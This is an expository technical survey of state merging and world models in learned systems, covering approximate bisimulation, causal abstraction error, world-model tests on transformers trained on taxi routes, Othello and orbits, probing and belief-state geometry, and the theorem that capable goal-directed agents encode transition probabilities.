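If state a is exactly equivalent to b, and b to c, then a is equivalent to c, but this doesn't hold for approximate similarity. For example, suppose there are eleven states, numbered 0 to 10, and state i sets off an alarm with probability i/10. Neighbouring states differ by only 0.1 in this probability, but state 0 never sets off the alarm and state 10 always does.

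One definition of approximate equivalence, *ε-bisimulation*, is the basis of Bian and Abate's bound. It only identifies which pairs of states are similar, and tolerances add up along a chain of such pairs. It doesn't divide the states into blocks. With failure probabilities of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 and a tolerance of 0.05, the middle state could join either neighbour but not both, so there is no single best division. Spork and colleagues prove that deciding whether two systems are approximately equivalent is NP-complete under two definitions that do require blocks.

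Practical shortcuts can also chain states together. Both grouping procedures that Ferns and colleagues tested measure a block's distance by its nearest members, so a block could gradually absorb all eleven alarm states. Checking the distance between a block's most different members would prevent this.

A weaker definition in the literature compares only the probabilities of moving into sets that contain every state similar to any of their members. Suppose one state always leads to alarm state 0 and another always leads to alarm state 10. Because each alarm state is similar to the next, any such set that contains one of them contains all eleven, so both starting states enter it with probability 1. The definition therefore counts the two starting states as similar, although after two steps one has certainly set off the alarm and the other certainly hasn't. Bian and Abate show that this can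 happen for any tolerance above zero.

The same value of e can allow different amounts of error under different definitions. If e = 0.1 limits the difference in probability for each destination block separately, ten blocks can each differ by 0.1, five upwards and five downwards, giving a total variation distance of 0.5. In models where events can happen at any time, some definitions set a tolerance on the *rate* of each event. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2025) shows that one such tolerance accepts both a change that moves a transition probability from 1/2 to 11/21 and a change that moves one from 1/2 to 1/21. A difference in rate that hardly affects a fast transition can almost eliminate a slow one. The paper therefore sets separate tolerances for where the system moves next and how soon.

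### Four ways a coarse model fails

Adding an action can invalidate a merge that was exact before, because the bound needs e to cover every action. In the original pump, adding "replace bearing" raises e from 0 to 0.9. If the merged model uses the average success rate of 0.45, its best plan is to keep replacing the bearing of any worn pump until the pump is sound. With γ at 0.99, the merged model gives a sound pump a value of 82.1 under this plan. The true value is 16.7, because a pump with a worn seal gets new bearings forever and earns nothing more. An operator who could tell the faults apart would get 31.0.

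Merging can fail when the task changes, because a new reward can distinguish states that share a block even if their transitions are identical. Suppose two suppliers' pumps behave alike, but a new tax of 0.5 per period applies to one of them. A model that has merged them can't represent which pump is taxed, and if it uses the average, its error is 0.25 in every period. Representations trained with bisimulation targets are particularly vulnerable, because the training favors discarding information that hasn't yet affected rewards.

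*A changed mix of states inside a block.* The right transition probability for an inexact merge depends on how common each state in the block is, and Kandemir and Çelikok point out that the agent doesn't know this mix. In the changed pump example, worn pumps fail with probability 0.25 if both faults are equally common, but 0.21 if 90% of the pumps have bad bearings. The operator's own decisions can change the mix. If the operator tries a new bearing once in every worn pump, about 91% of those still worn will have bad seals, and the average chance that a worn pump fails on the next run rises from 0.25 to 0.29.

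Merging can hide a rare state in a common block. Suppose one worn pump in 1,000 has a cracked casing and will burst on its next run with probability 0.9, while the others never burst. A model that merges all worn pumps gives each one a 0.0009 chance of bursting. It is calibrated, and its average one-step error is only about 0.002. If a burst costs 1,000 and withdrawing a pump costs 2, running every pump is the best policy under the model, at an expected cost of 0.9 per pump. Withdrawing only the cracked ones would reduce that to 0.002. The tolerance e does reveal the problem, because it depends on the most different members of a block and is 0.9 here. But estimating e requires examples of the rare state, and a sample of 1,000 worn pumps has a 37% chance of containing none.

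### A bad merge that its own data cannot refute

Kandemir and Çelikok construct a case where an agent fails to discover a bad merge by acting on it and checking its predictions. After the start, the environment is in one of two states, A or B, until the agent reaches a goal. In A, one action has a small chance of reaching the goal, and in B, only the other action does. Every move that doesn't reach the goal leads to A or B with equal probability, whatever happened before. The correct model keeps A and B separate, and the coarse model merges them.

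The agent chooses between the models by how well each predicts its own next state. The correct model has to predict whether A or B comes next. Because the two are equally likely, each such prediction lowers its log-likelihood by about 0.69 *nats*, the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms. The coarse model has only one label for both states, so it avoids this loss. In the long run, it therefore outscores the correct model by at least 0.44 nats per attempt at the task, whatever policy the agent follows.

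Acting through the coarse model doesn't reveal the mistake either. The agent can't tell A from B, so whichever action it takes is right half the time, and the merged state leads to the goal with a constant probability, exactly as the coarse model predicts. Adding reward prediction to the score doesn't help, because both models predict rewards perfectly. After an initial period, the agent loses at least 1/128 of the maximum reward on every attempt, and more data never reduces this loss.

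The proof covers agents that score a merge by its own labels. These include simplified versions of methods that predict latent states without reconstructing observations. Safeguards against mapping every input to one constant don't exclude the coarse model, since it still uses three labels. An agent can avoid this problem by comparing the models on a shared target, for example by testing how well each supports predictions of value. Predicting the raw observations would also expose the difference between A and B. But Kandemir and Çelikok show that an agent that seeks information about observations can prefer a worse action because it produces more varied observations.

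The result shows that the failure can happen but doesn't show that it is common. The environment has only four states, and its coin tosses exactly hide the difference between A and B. The paper is a preprint, and according to its disclosure, AI agents found the counterexamples for its lower bounds, but the central argument here is simple enough to check by hand.

### Error measured under interventions

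A test for bad merges should therefore include actions chosen to expose them, and compare the results with what happens in the real environment. The theory of *causal abstraction* provides an error measure of this kind. It relates a detailed causal model to a coarse one with one map from detailed to coarse states and another from detailed to coarse interventions.

To predict the effect of an intervention, one can either intervene in the detailed model and translate the result into coarse terms, or translate first and intervene in the coarse model. The *abstraction error* is the distance between the two resulting distributions. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) combines this error over a set of interventions and a set of *environments*, where an environment is a distribution of the background factors that the model doesn't explain.

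For the original pump, the intervention is to replace the bearing, and the environment determines the mix of faults. The merged model again predicts a success rate of 0.45.

| Share of worn pumps with a bad bearing | Real success rate | Abstraction error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Under "run", the error is zero for every mix. A single round of replacements also shows no error if the fleet has equal numbers of both faults. Detecting the error therefore requires both replacements and an unequal mix of faults.

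Demanding zero error in every possible environment would rule out most useful merges. Felekis and colleagues propose instead learning the map that minimises the worst-case error, averaged over interventions, across environments within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the observed one. If the chosen range covered mixes from 20% to 80% bad bearings, for example, the merged pump model's worst error for a replacement would be 0.27. Their method assumes that no unobserved factor affects several variables at once, and someone still has to choose the interventions and the range of environments. The error leaves out any intervention that wasn't chosen, however badly the merged model predicts its effects.

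## How can one find out which states a trained model merges?

To calculate the loss a merge causes, you need to know which states share a block. A trained neural network contains no explicit list of these states, so you have to infer them from its outputs, its internal activity, or how it learns a new task.

### Why next-token accuracy misleads

Most of the networks in this section are *transformers*, the type used in most language models. They learn to predict the next *token*, or item in a sequence, such as a word, a move in a game or a turn on a route. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show that the obvious test, checking whether the predicted token is legal in the true state, can be badly misleading.

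In cumulative Connect-4, two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal if its column has room. Suppose a model gives every column a probability of 1/7 after any sequence of moves. If the board has 1,000 rows, no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of the states. Every move the model predicts in these states is legal, although its predictions contain no information about the board.

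Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that identifies exactly the legal next tokens in every state also gets all longer sequences right. But a model can make only small errors on next tokens and still be entirely wrong about the state.

Their remedy comes from the *Myhill–Nerode theorem*, a 1950s result about *deterministic finite automata*, which are systems with finitely many states in which each legal token leads to exactly one next state. In the smallest automaton for a given set of legal sequences, any two states have at least one continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other. This is the predictive equivalence of histories described earlier, with "possible or impossible" in place of probabilities.

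The continuation that separates two states can be long. For one pair of Connect-4 boards in the paper, the shortest such continuation has four moves, so a test of single moves can't tell the boards apart. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both boards.

### Compression and distinction

The *boundary* B(q₁, q₂) of two states q₁ and q₂ contains the sequences that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ only at their last token. For example, suppose the only free places are in column 1, with two on board q₁ and one on board q₂. Both boards allow the same next move, and the boundary is the single sequence "column 1, column 1".

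A trained model has a boundary too. Let s₁ and s₂ be histories that lead to q₁ and q₂. The model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01. Write L̂(s) for the continuations that it accepts after history s, and B̂(s₁, s₂) for the boundary that results. Vafa and colleagues compare the two boundaries with

boundary recall = |B ∩ (L̂(s₁) ∖ L̂(s₂))| / |B|,

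boundary precision = |B̂ ∩ (L(q₁) ∖ L(q₂))| / |B̂|,

where vertical bars count sequences and ∖ means "but not in". Recall is the share of the truly separating sequences that also separate the histories in the model. Precision is the share of the model's separating sequences that truly separate the states.

The *distinction* test applies both measures to pairs of different states, so low recall suggests merging. The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary is empty, so the pair passes only if the model's boundary is empty too. A failure suggests that the model has treated one state as two, which is the opposite of merging. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board accepts the same continuations after any history, so it passes every compression test but has a recall of zero on every pair of different boards.

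Listing every continuation would take too long, so Vafa and colleagues sample 30 of them after the first history and check whether the model also accepts them after the second.

### The Manhattan taxi models

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consists of an origin, a destination, a series of compass directions and an end token. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

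They trained models on three kinds of route: shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from 2014, shortest paths under simulated traffic, and random walks. The model trained on the first kind had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each. The state probe in the table is a small classifier trained to predict the current intersection from the network's internal activity.

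| Training routes | Next token legal | State probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs, but it missed 80% of the sequences that separate different states and failed the compression test for 90% of states. The random-walk model separated different states almost perfectly but failed half of the compression tests.

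To see whether this matters in use, Vafa and colleagues introduced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones. The share of valid rides from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns at random, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. When they replaced three quarters of the random-walk model's turns, it still completed 74% of rides if the replacements were random, and 51% if they were the legal turns the model assigned the lowest probability.

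They also drew the street map implied by each model's routes. The random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent and that occasional errors could not explain the result.

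The compression score of 0.50 could reflect rare errors, because a single mismatch anywhere in 30 continuations fails the pair. If continuations average 50 turns, each pair is tested on about 1,500 turns, and a mismatch rate of about one in 2,200 turns would fail half of the pairs. When Vafa and colleagues tested single-turn continuations, the same model scored 100%.

The scores also depend on the probability threshold for accepting a turn. At a threshold of 0.01, a legal turn with a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other counts as a mismatch. With a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk model scored 0.99 on compression, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11 because it also accepted illegal turns. None of the thresholds tested gave high scores on every measure.

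### Othello and logic puzzles

In the board game Othello, players place pieces on an 8-by-8 board and flip their opponent's pieces. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models that predict the next move. One model was trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
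| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The models handled detours as well as these scores would suggest. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, 5% of the championship model's games remained valid, compared with 97% for the synthetic model. In both Othello and the taxi study, varied data produced a better model than expert data. Good players and efficient drivers visit few of the possible states, so their records leave out most of them.

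The third application was a puzzle about three people in three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is in seat 1", rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain. Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models two sets of statements that left the same arrangements open, then asked whether further statements were possible. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The best compression score in the paper's table was 0.53, from the largest Qwen 1.5 model, which contradicts the claim in the paper's text that no model exceeded 40%. No model had a distinction recall above 0.57.

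These scores don't show that the language models lack a coherent picture of the seats, because a pair of statement sets fails if the answers differ on even one of five further statements. If GPT-4 misjudged each statement at random 16% of the time, it would score about 0.21. The eight models date from 2023 and 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current systems. *HalluWorld*, the 2026 benchmark described earlier, tests more recent models but doesn't compare continuations after equivalent histories.

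The tests also require an environment with finitely many states, no randomness and known rules. Because they check only what is possible, they can miss differences in probability. For the pump with limited inspections, a failed replacement lowers the chance that a new bearing will help from 0.45 to about 0.08. Both values are above the 0.01 threshold, so the tests would count the histories before and after the replacement as the same state. Vafa and colleagues expect the idea to extend to richer environments but leave that to future work.

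### Probing and editing internal activity

A *probe*, like the one in the taxi study, examines a network's internal activity, which the continuation tests ignore. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters that receives only lists of moves. Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced it in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). For each of the board's 64 squares, they trained a probe, a small neural network, to read from Othello-GPT's activity whether the square was black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained model and 26.2% of the time on one with random weights.

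The comparison with random weights is essential because a probe can compute part of the answer itself. The list of moves already determines which squares have pieces on them, so even an untrained network passes on information that the probe can use.

Li and colleagues' linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, performed close to chance. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and its activity encodes whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes worked when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty". The earlier failure could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the network had merged different boards, but a failed probe may only mean that the researcher used the wrong description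 of the state.

A successful probe shows that the network's activity differs between two states, but the network may not use the difference. In the pump example, a network's activity could reveal which part is worn even if its output still gave every new bearing a 0.45 chance of working. To test whether a network used the difference, Li and colleagues edited its activity until the probes' output matched a board with one square changed, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the new board. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment by adding a single vector at each layer. In both cases, the predictions changed to fit the edited board, which is much stronger evidence that the network uses the difference than the probe's accuracy is.

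Even so, the edits don't establish that the network computes one coherent board. A 2024 post by jylin04 and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", or many local rules that each cover certain patterns of moves. One rule might mark a square as "yours" whenever a particular move has just flipped a particular line. Together, such rules could produce a board that probes can read and researchers can edit. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes work even on a single-layer version. This fits the heuristics account, since one layer has little room to update a board move by move.

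The objection that many rules don't amount to a world model matters less if the rules cover every case. The model trained on synthetic games passed nearly all of the compression and distinction tests and was robust to detours, so any gaps in its rules for legal moves are rare. The objection is stronger for new tasks, where those rules may not be enough.

### A second look at the taxi map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, used probes and edits to re-examine the taxi model trained on random walks. They argue that its internal map is accurate but that the model sometimes fails to track its position on that map.

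For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections to get a direction representing that intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, choosing the closest average identified the taxi's position correctly on at least 90% of visits. They then subtracted the direction for the taxi's real position and added the direction for another intersection next to the goal. The model's next turn was correct for the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8% when they used directions for random intersections and 0% without the edit.

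The model also encodes which streets connect the intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted one intersection's direction and then gave the model a turn, the direction that grew most belonged to the correct next intersection for 77% of streets. The correct intersection's direction was among the five that grew most for 93% of streets.

The errors come from how the network stores this map. It represents about 4,500 intersections as directions that lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the direction for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This tends to happen on long rides that are still far from their goal. Such situations made up 0.1% of the situations in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the rides used to produce the reconstructed map.

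Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, 94 of which had failed it. In all 146, the network's activity at the end of both routes indicated the correct shared intersection. When they kept the routes fixed and changed only the goal, from nearby locations to the most distant ones, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17 and illegal turns rose from 0.06 to 9.2 per thousand. A low score can therefore come from errors later in the continuation, even if the model starts both continuations from the same place.

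This is good evidence against reading the score of 0.50 as proof of a broken map, but it doesn't explain the whole shortfall. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every turn, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, well short of 1. The two routes could also leave other traces in the activity that affect later turns, even when both give the correct position.

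The defence also applies only to the random-walk model. In the two shortest-path models, the same method reliably recovered the position for only 13% and 17% of intersections. The original state probe had scored above 0.90 on these models, so the choice of method can greatly affect how much of a state one finds inside a network.

Intersections with the same set of legal turns tend to have similar directions, which Beckmann and colleagues call *affordance packing*. This makes many mix-ups between intersections harmless, because the same turns are legal at both. These intersections are not merged, since the method could still tell them apart. Early in training, the network encoded which turns were legal before it could reliably separate the intersections that shared them.

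Changing the training objective may reduce the errors. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, and reports a reconstructed map closer to the real one. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of equal size, this objective increased the share of streets a probe could recover, from 82% to 95%, but raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.56. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* reports that training a network to predict several tokens at once improves compression and robustness to detours.

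### Belief states

In the taxi and Othello studies, the history determines the state exactly. When part of the state is hidden, a model can at best have a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the history. For the pump that shows only "worn", a failed replacement lowers the probability that the bearing is the bad part from 0.5 to 0.09.

Each of these beliefs is a point on a line from "certainly the seal" to "certainly the bearing". With three hidden states, the line becomes a triangle, and the beliefs that different histories produce can form an intricate pattern inside it. If a network tracks the beliefs, two histories should produce activity at the same point exactly when they lead to the same belief, so the pattern would show directly which histories the network merges.

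Adam Shai and colleagues looked for such patterns in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). They trained small transformers on tokens from *hidden Markov models*, which move at random between hidden states and emit tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. For one of these models, theory predicts a fractal pattern of beliefs. They found a linear projection of the transformer's *residual stream*, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, that closely matched this fractal. The match became closer as the transformer's predictions improved.

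*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derives how attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, limits how a transformer can update beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to two interacting agents. If the agents' hidden states start uncorrelated, an observer's joint belief remains a product of one belief about each agent, and transformers trained on such interactions develop a separate linear representation for each.

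It is less clear whether language models trained on ordinary text do the same. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that in Shai and colleagues' experiments, the hidden Markov model generates the entire toy language. In ordinary text, nobody knows the true hidden states, so there is no predicted pattern to compare the model with.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches a pretrained language model for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. Such a shape can also arise without any mixture of beliefs, when several internal features each cover a different range of one ordinary variable. The paper describes its results as preliminary.

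### What a model learns easily

A network may encode a distinction and still fail to use it on a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this with an *inductive-bias probe* in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* An inductive bias is a tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when data are scarce.

For an environment with finitely many states, the procedure is:

1. Assign each state a label of 0 or 1 at random.
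2. Train the model further on about 100 histories with their states' labels.
3. Collect its predictions for histories it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

If a model generalises by state, two histories that lead to the same state should get the same prediction each time, even though no single prediction is correct for states the model never saw labelled. A score called R-IB, for respecting state, measures how often they do. Histories that lead to different states should often get different predictions. D-IB, for distinguishing state, measures how often this happens, and a low score is the sign of merging. Vafa and colleagues scale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

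On Othello, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. An untrained transformer put through the same procedure scored 0.71 and 0.84. As measured by D-IB, training made the network more likely to treat different boards alike.

Vafa and colleagues then tested which boards the model treated alike. D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves, so the model distinguished less between boards that allowed the same moves. The gap was in the same direction for all five kinds of network they tested. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. The model seems to generalise from what matters for the next move, as the taxi model did when it grouped intersections.

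But the network still held information about the rest of the board. In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict which colour had more pieces on the board, which the legal moves alone don't reveal. The transformer pretrained to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without pretraining. When the number of labelled examples used in the probe rose from 100 to 500, the pretrained transformer's D-IB rose to 0.85 and its R-IB fell to 0.58. The probe therefore measures which distinctions a model uses first when it has few labelled examples, and a low score is not evidence that the other distinctions are missing.

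### Orbits without Newton

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is exact). Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and it determines all later positions. If the network had learned this structure, it should need only a few examples to learn other quantities that depend on the state.

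It didn't generalise this way. After further training on 1% of the force vectors in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples, such as one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A simple predictor given the true state recovered the right law every time.

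That comparison favours the simple predictor, because the strength of the force can't be inferred from positions alone. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a light planet's orbit hardly does. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two force measurements from each test system in the training data. Their test on our solar system avoids the problem, because they scaled the forces so that each planet's largest was 1. The network failed that test too.

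In an additional test, Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) ten force values from each of five solar systems, without saying that they were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor, but five systems are too few to support a general conclusion.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the transformer's failure to design choices. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. It learned this imperfectly, and a linear readout of the coordinates from its token representations reached an R² of only 0.86, too rough for computing distances accurately.

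Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer continuous coordinates and added noise to its inputs during training, so that it learned to tolerate its own errors. They then varied how many past positions the model could use and measured how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from its activity.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
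| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Johannes Kepler did, while one given only two positions computes something like Newton's force. The ellipse-fitting networks had lower prediction error, despite being less Newtonian, because a fit to many points averages out noise.

These experiments used a simpler setting, with one planet at a time and the same gravitational strength throughout. The evidence also comes from probes, which show that a network encodes the force. They don't show that the network would generalise from it, which is what the inductive-bias probe tests.

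A network that predicts a planet's motion from its last two positions and one that fits an ellipse to the last hundred can merge the same states. When the strength of gravity is fixed, the planet's position and velocity determine the ellipse, and the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine the velocity. No test of merging on undisturbed orbits could therefore tell the two networks apart. If a collision suddenly changed the planet's speed, the first network could be accurate again after two new observations, while the second would still be using points from the old orbit.

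## What does success at goals reveal about an agent's world model?

Researchers can study an agent's world model by giving it goals and watching what it does, as well as by reading its output sequences or internal activity. This matters most for "model-free" agents, which learn directly which actions to take and have no separate predictor. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a model, because an agent can use the world itself as its model. Richens and colleagues prove that this has a limit, because if an agent reaches a wide enough range of goals, the environment's transition probabilities can be worked out from its choices alone.

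### Goals and their depth

In this setting, a *simple goal* is a set of acceptable states or actions, one of which must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A *sequential goal* is an ordered list of simple goals, and its *depth* is the number of goals on the list. "Eventually run a pump with a worn bearing, then see it fail in the next period" has a depth of 2. A *composite goal* is a set of sequential goals, and the agent succeeds if it achieves any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a composite goal is the depth of its longest sequential goal.

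The agent's *failure rate* δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability q, the agent must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)q. With δ = 0.04, an agent must succeed at least 48% of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves half the time. Suppose this holds for every composite goal of depth n or less. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

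|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ), for n > 1.

### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof gives a procedure for computing P̂. It requires that every state be reachable from every other, so we suppose the operator of the original pump can also replace a failed pump with a new one. A pump with a worn bearing fails with probability 0.2 when it runs, and we want to recover this number from an agent's choices.

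We offer the agent a composite goal with two options. Both involve running a pump with a worn bearing 24 times, returning to that condition after each try. In the first option, the agent must start by running the pump, and it succeeds if the pump fails on at most k of the 24 tries. In the second, it must start by replacing the bearing, and it succeeds if the pump fails on more than k tries. The agent can't influence the result of any try, so it can only choose between the options, and its first action reveals its choice.

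The number of failures follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances of success:

| k | At most k failures | More than k failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

A perfect agent picks the second option up to k = 4 and the first from k = 5. It switches at the median number of failures, so the estimate is 5/24, or about 0.21. An agent with a failure rate of 0.04 can pick the worse option only when the two are almost equal, such as 49% against 51%, so it has to switch at the same point here.

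The method uses only the agent's first action, so the agent never has to carry out the 24 tries. If we choose each k by halving the remaining range, five questions are enough to find the switch. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

### What the bound leaves open

The goal above has a depth of 49, one for the first action and two for each of its 24 tries. A 25th try would raise the depth to 51, above the limit of 50. With n = 50 and δ = 0.04, the bound is 0.10 for a transition with P = 0.5. For P = 0.01, it is 0.02, twice the probability.

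A transition with probability 0.01 has a 79% chance of never occurring in 24 tries. The agent therefore prefers "at most zero" from the start, just as it would if the transition were impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent may not have to learn some rare transitions. This is right for an agent whose guarantee covers only these questions, which are the only ones the proof requires. A guarantee over every goal requires more, because failure is measured relative to the best policy. If the goal is a rare outcome that only one action can produce, the agent has to choose that action, however small the chance.

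For common transitions, the bound is looser than necessary because the same formula must also cover agents that usually fail. With 24 tries and δ = 0.04, a direct calculation from the binomial distribution gives a largest possible error of about 0.03 for any P. Long sequences of goals are informative even when the agent rarely completes them. At a depth of 501, an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate still gives a bound of 0.10 for P = 0.5.

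Richens and colleagues prove a different result for short-sighted agents, which are perfect at goals due immediately after their first action but have no guarantee for anything longer. The choices of such an agent put no limit on any single transition probability. For example, if the goal is to have a pump with a worn bearing in sound condition by the next period, the agent replaces the bearing. This shows that replacing the bearing works at least as often as running the pump, but not whether it works 90% or 10% of the time. The proof uses an environment where every action has the same effect. Every choice is then equally good, so any pattern of choices fits any value of the probability. A short-sighted agent still has to know which action is best for each outcome, but that is much less than a world model.

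### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
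| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The errors were still low for the well-trained agents, which suggests that the method works when an agent does well on average but fails at some goals.

More training reduced the error throughout, but increasing the depth beyond 50 made little difference, probably because these agents were model-based. Each one built an explicit model from its training data and planned with it, so deeper questions could only recover that model more exactly, including its mistakes. The experiment shows that one can recover a model from the choices of an agent known to have one. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that this also works for a capable agent trained without an explicit model.

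### From information to a model inside the agent

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must see the full state and always respond to the same goal and history with the same action. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and see only part of the state, so an agent can't avoid learning its environment by randomising. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav also allow hidden states, but assume that the environment can be reset to recreate the same history and question the agent again. They recover a model of the observations, which for a pump that shows only "worn" would be the chance of each future reading.

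None of this settles whether the agent *contains* a world model. The extraction method supports the view that it does, because the method is the same for every agent and environment and its only input is the agent's policy. Any information about the environment's probabilities must therefore come from the agent, whereas a probe may supply some of the information itself. The agent's internal activity also determines its choices, so that activity must contain the same information.

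However, an agent could satisfy the theorem without any part of it predicting anything. Suppose the agent is only a huge lookup table that lists the right action for every goal and history. To learn how often a worn pump fails, someone would have to compare several entries and work out the answer themselves. Such a table would be far too large to build, so a compact network that makes equally good choices probably does compute something like the probabilities. This argument depends on efficiency, which the proof doesn't cover.

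The disagreement is partly about what counts as a model. If a model is anything from which one can infer the transition probabilities, even the table has one. If a model has to produce predictions that the agent uses, the theorem doesn't show that the agent has one. Richens and colleagues claim only a model in the first sense. They state that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning, and that the proof supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The title *General agents contain world models* is easy to read as a stronger claim, and so is the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025).

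Even the weaker claim goes further than the *good regulator theorem* of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that every good controller must model the system it controls. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows only that a certain kind of controller responds deterministically. A controller that always took the same action would count as a model in that sense, although it would predict nothing.

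The theorem's main practical weakness is that its premise compares the agent's failure rate with the best possible policy, and calculating how well that policy would do generally requires the true transition probabilities. Success at ordinary tasks is weaker evidence, because an agent can often look around and try things before committing. The either-or goals don't allow this, because the agent's first action commits it. The method can also miss knowledge, because an agent that knows the probabilities but plans badly will fail the goals.

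### Certifying one transition at a time

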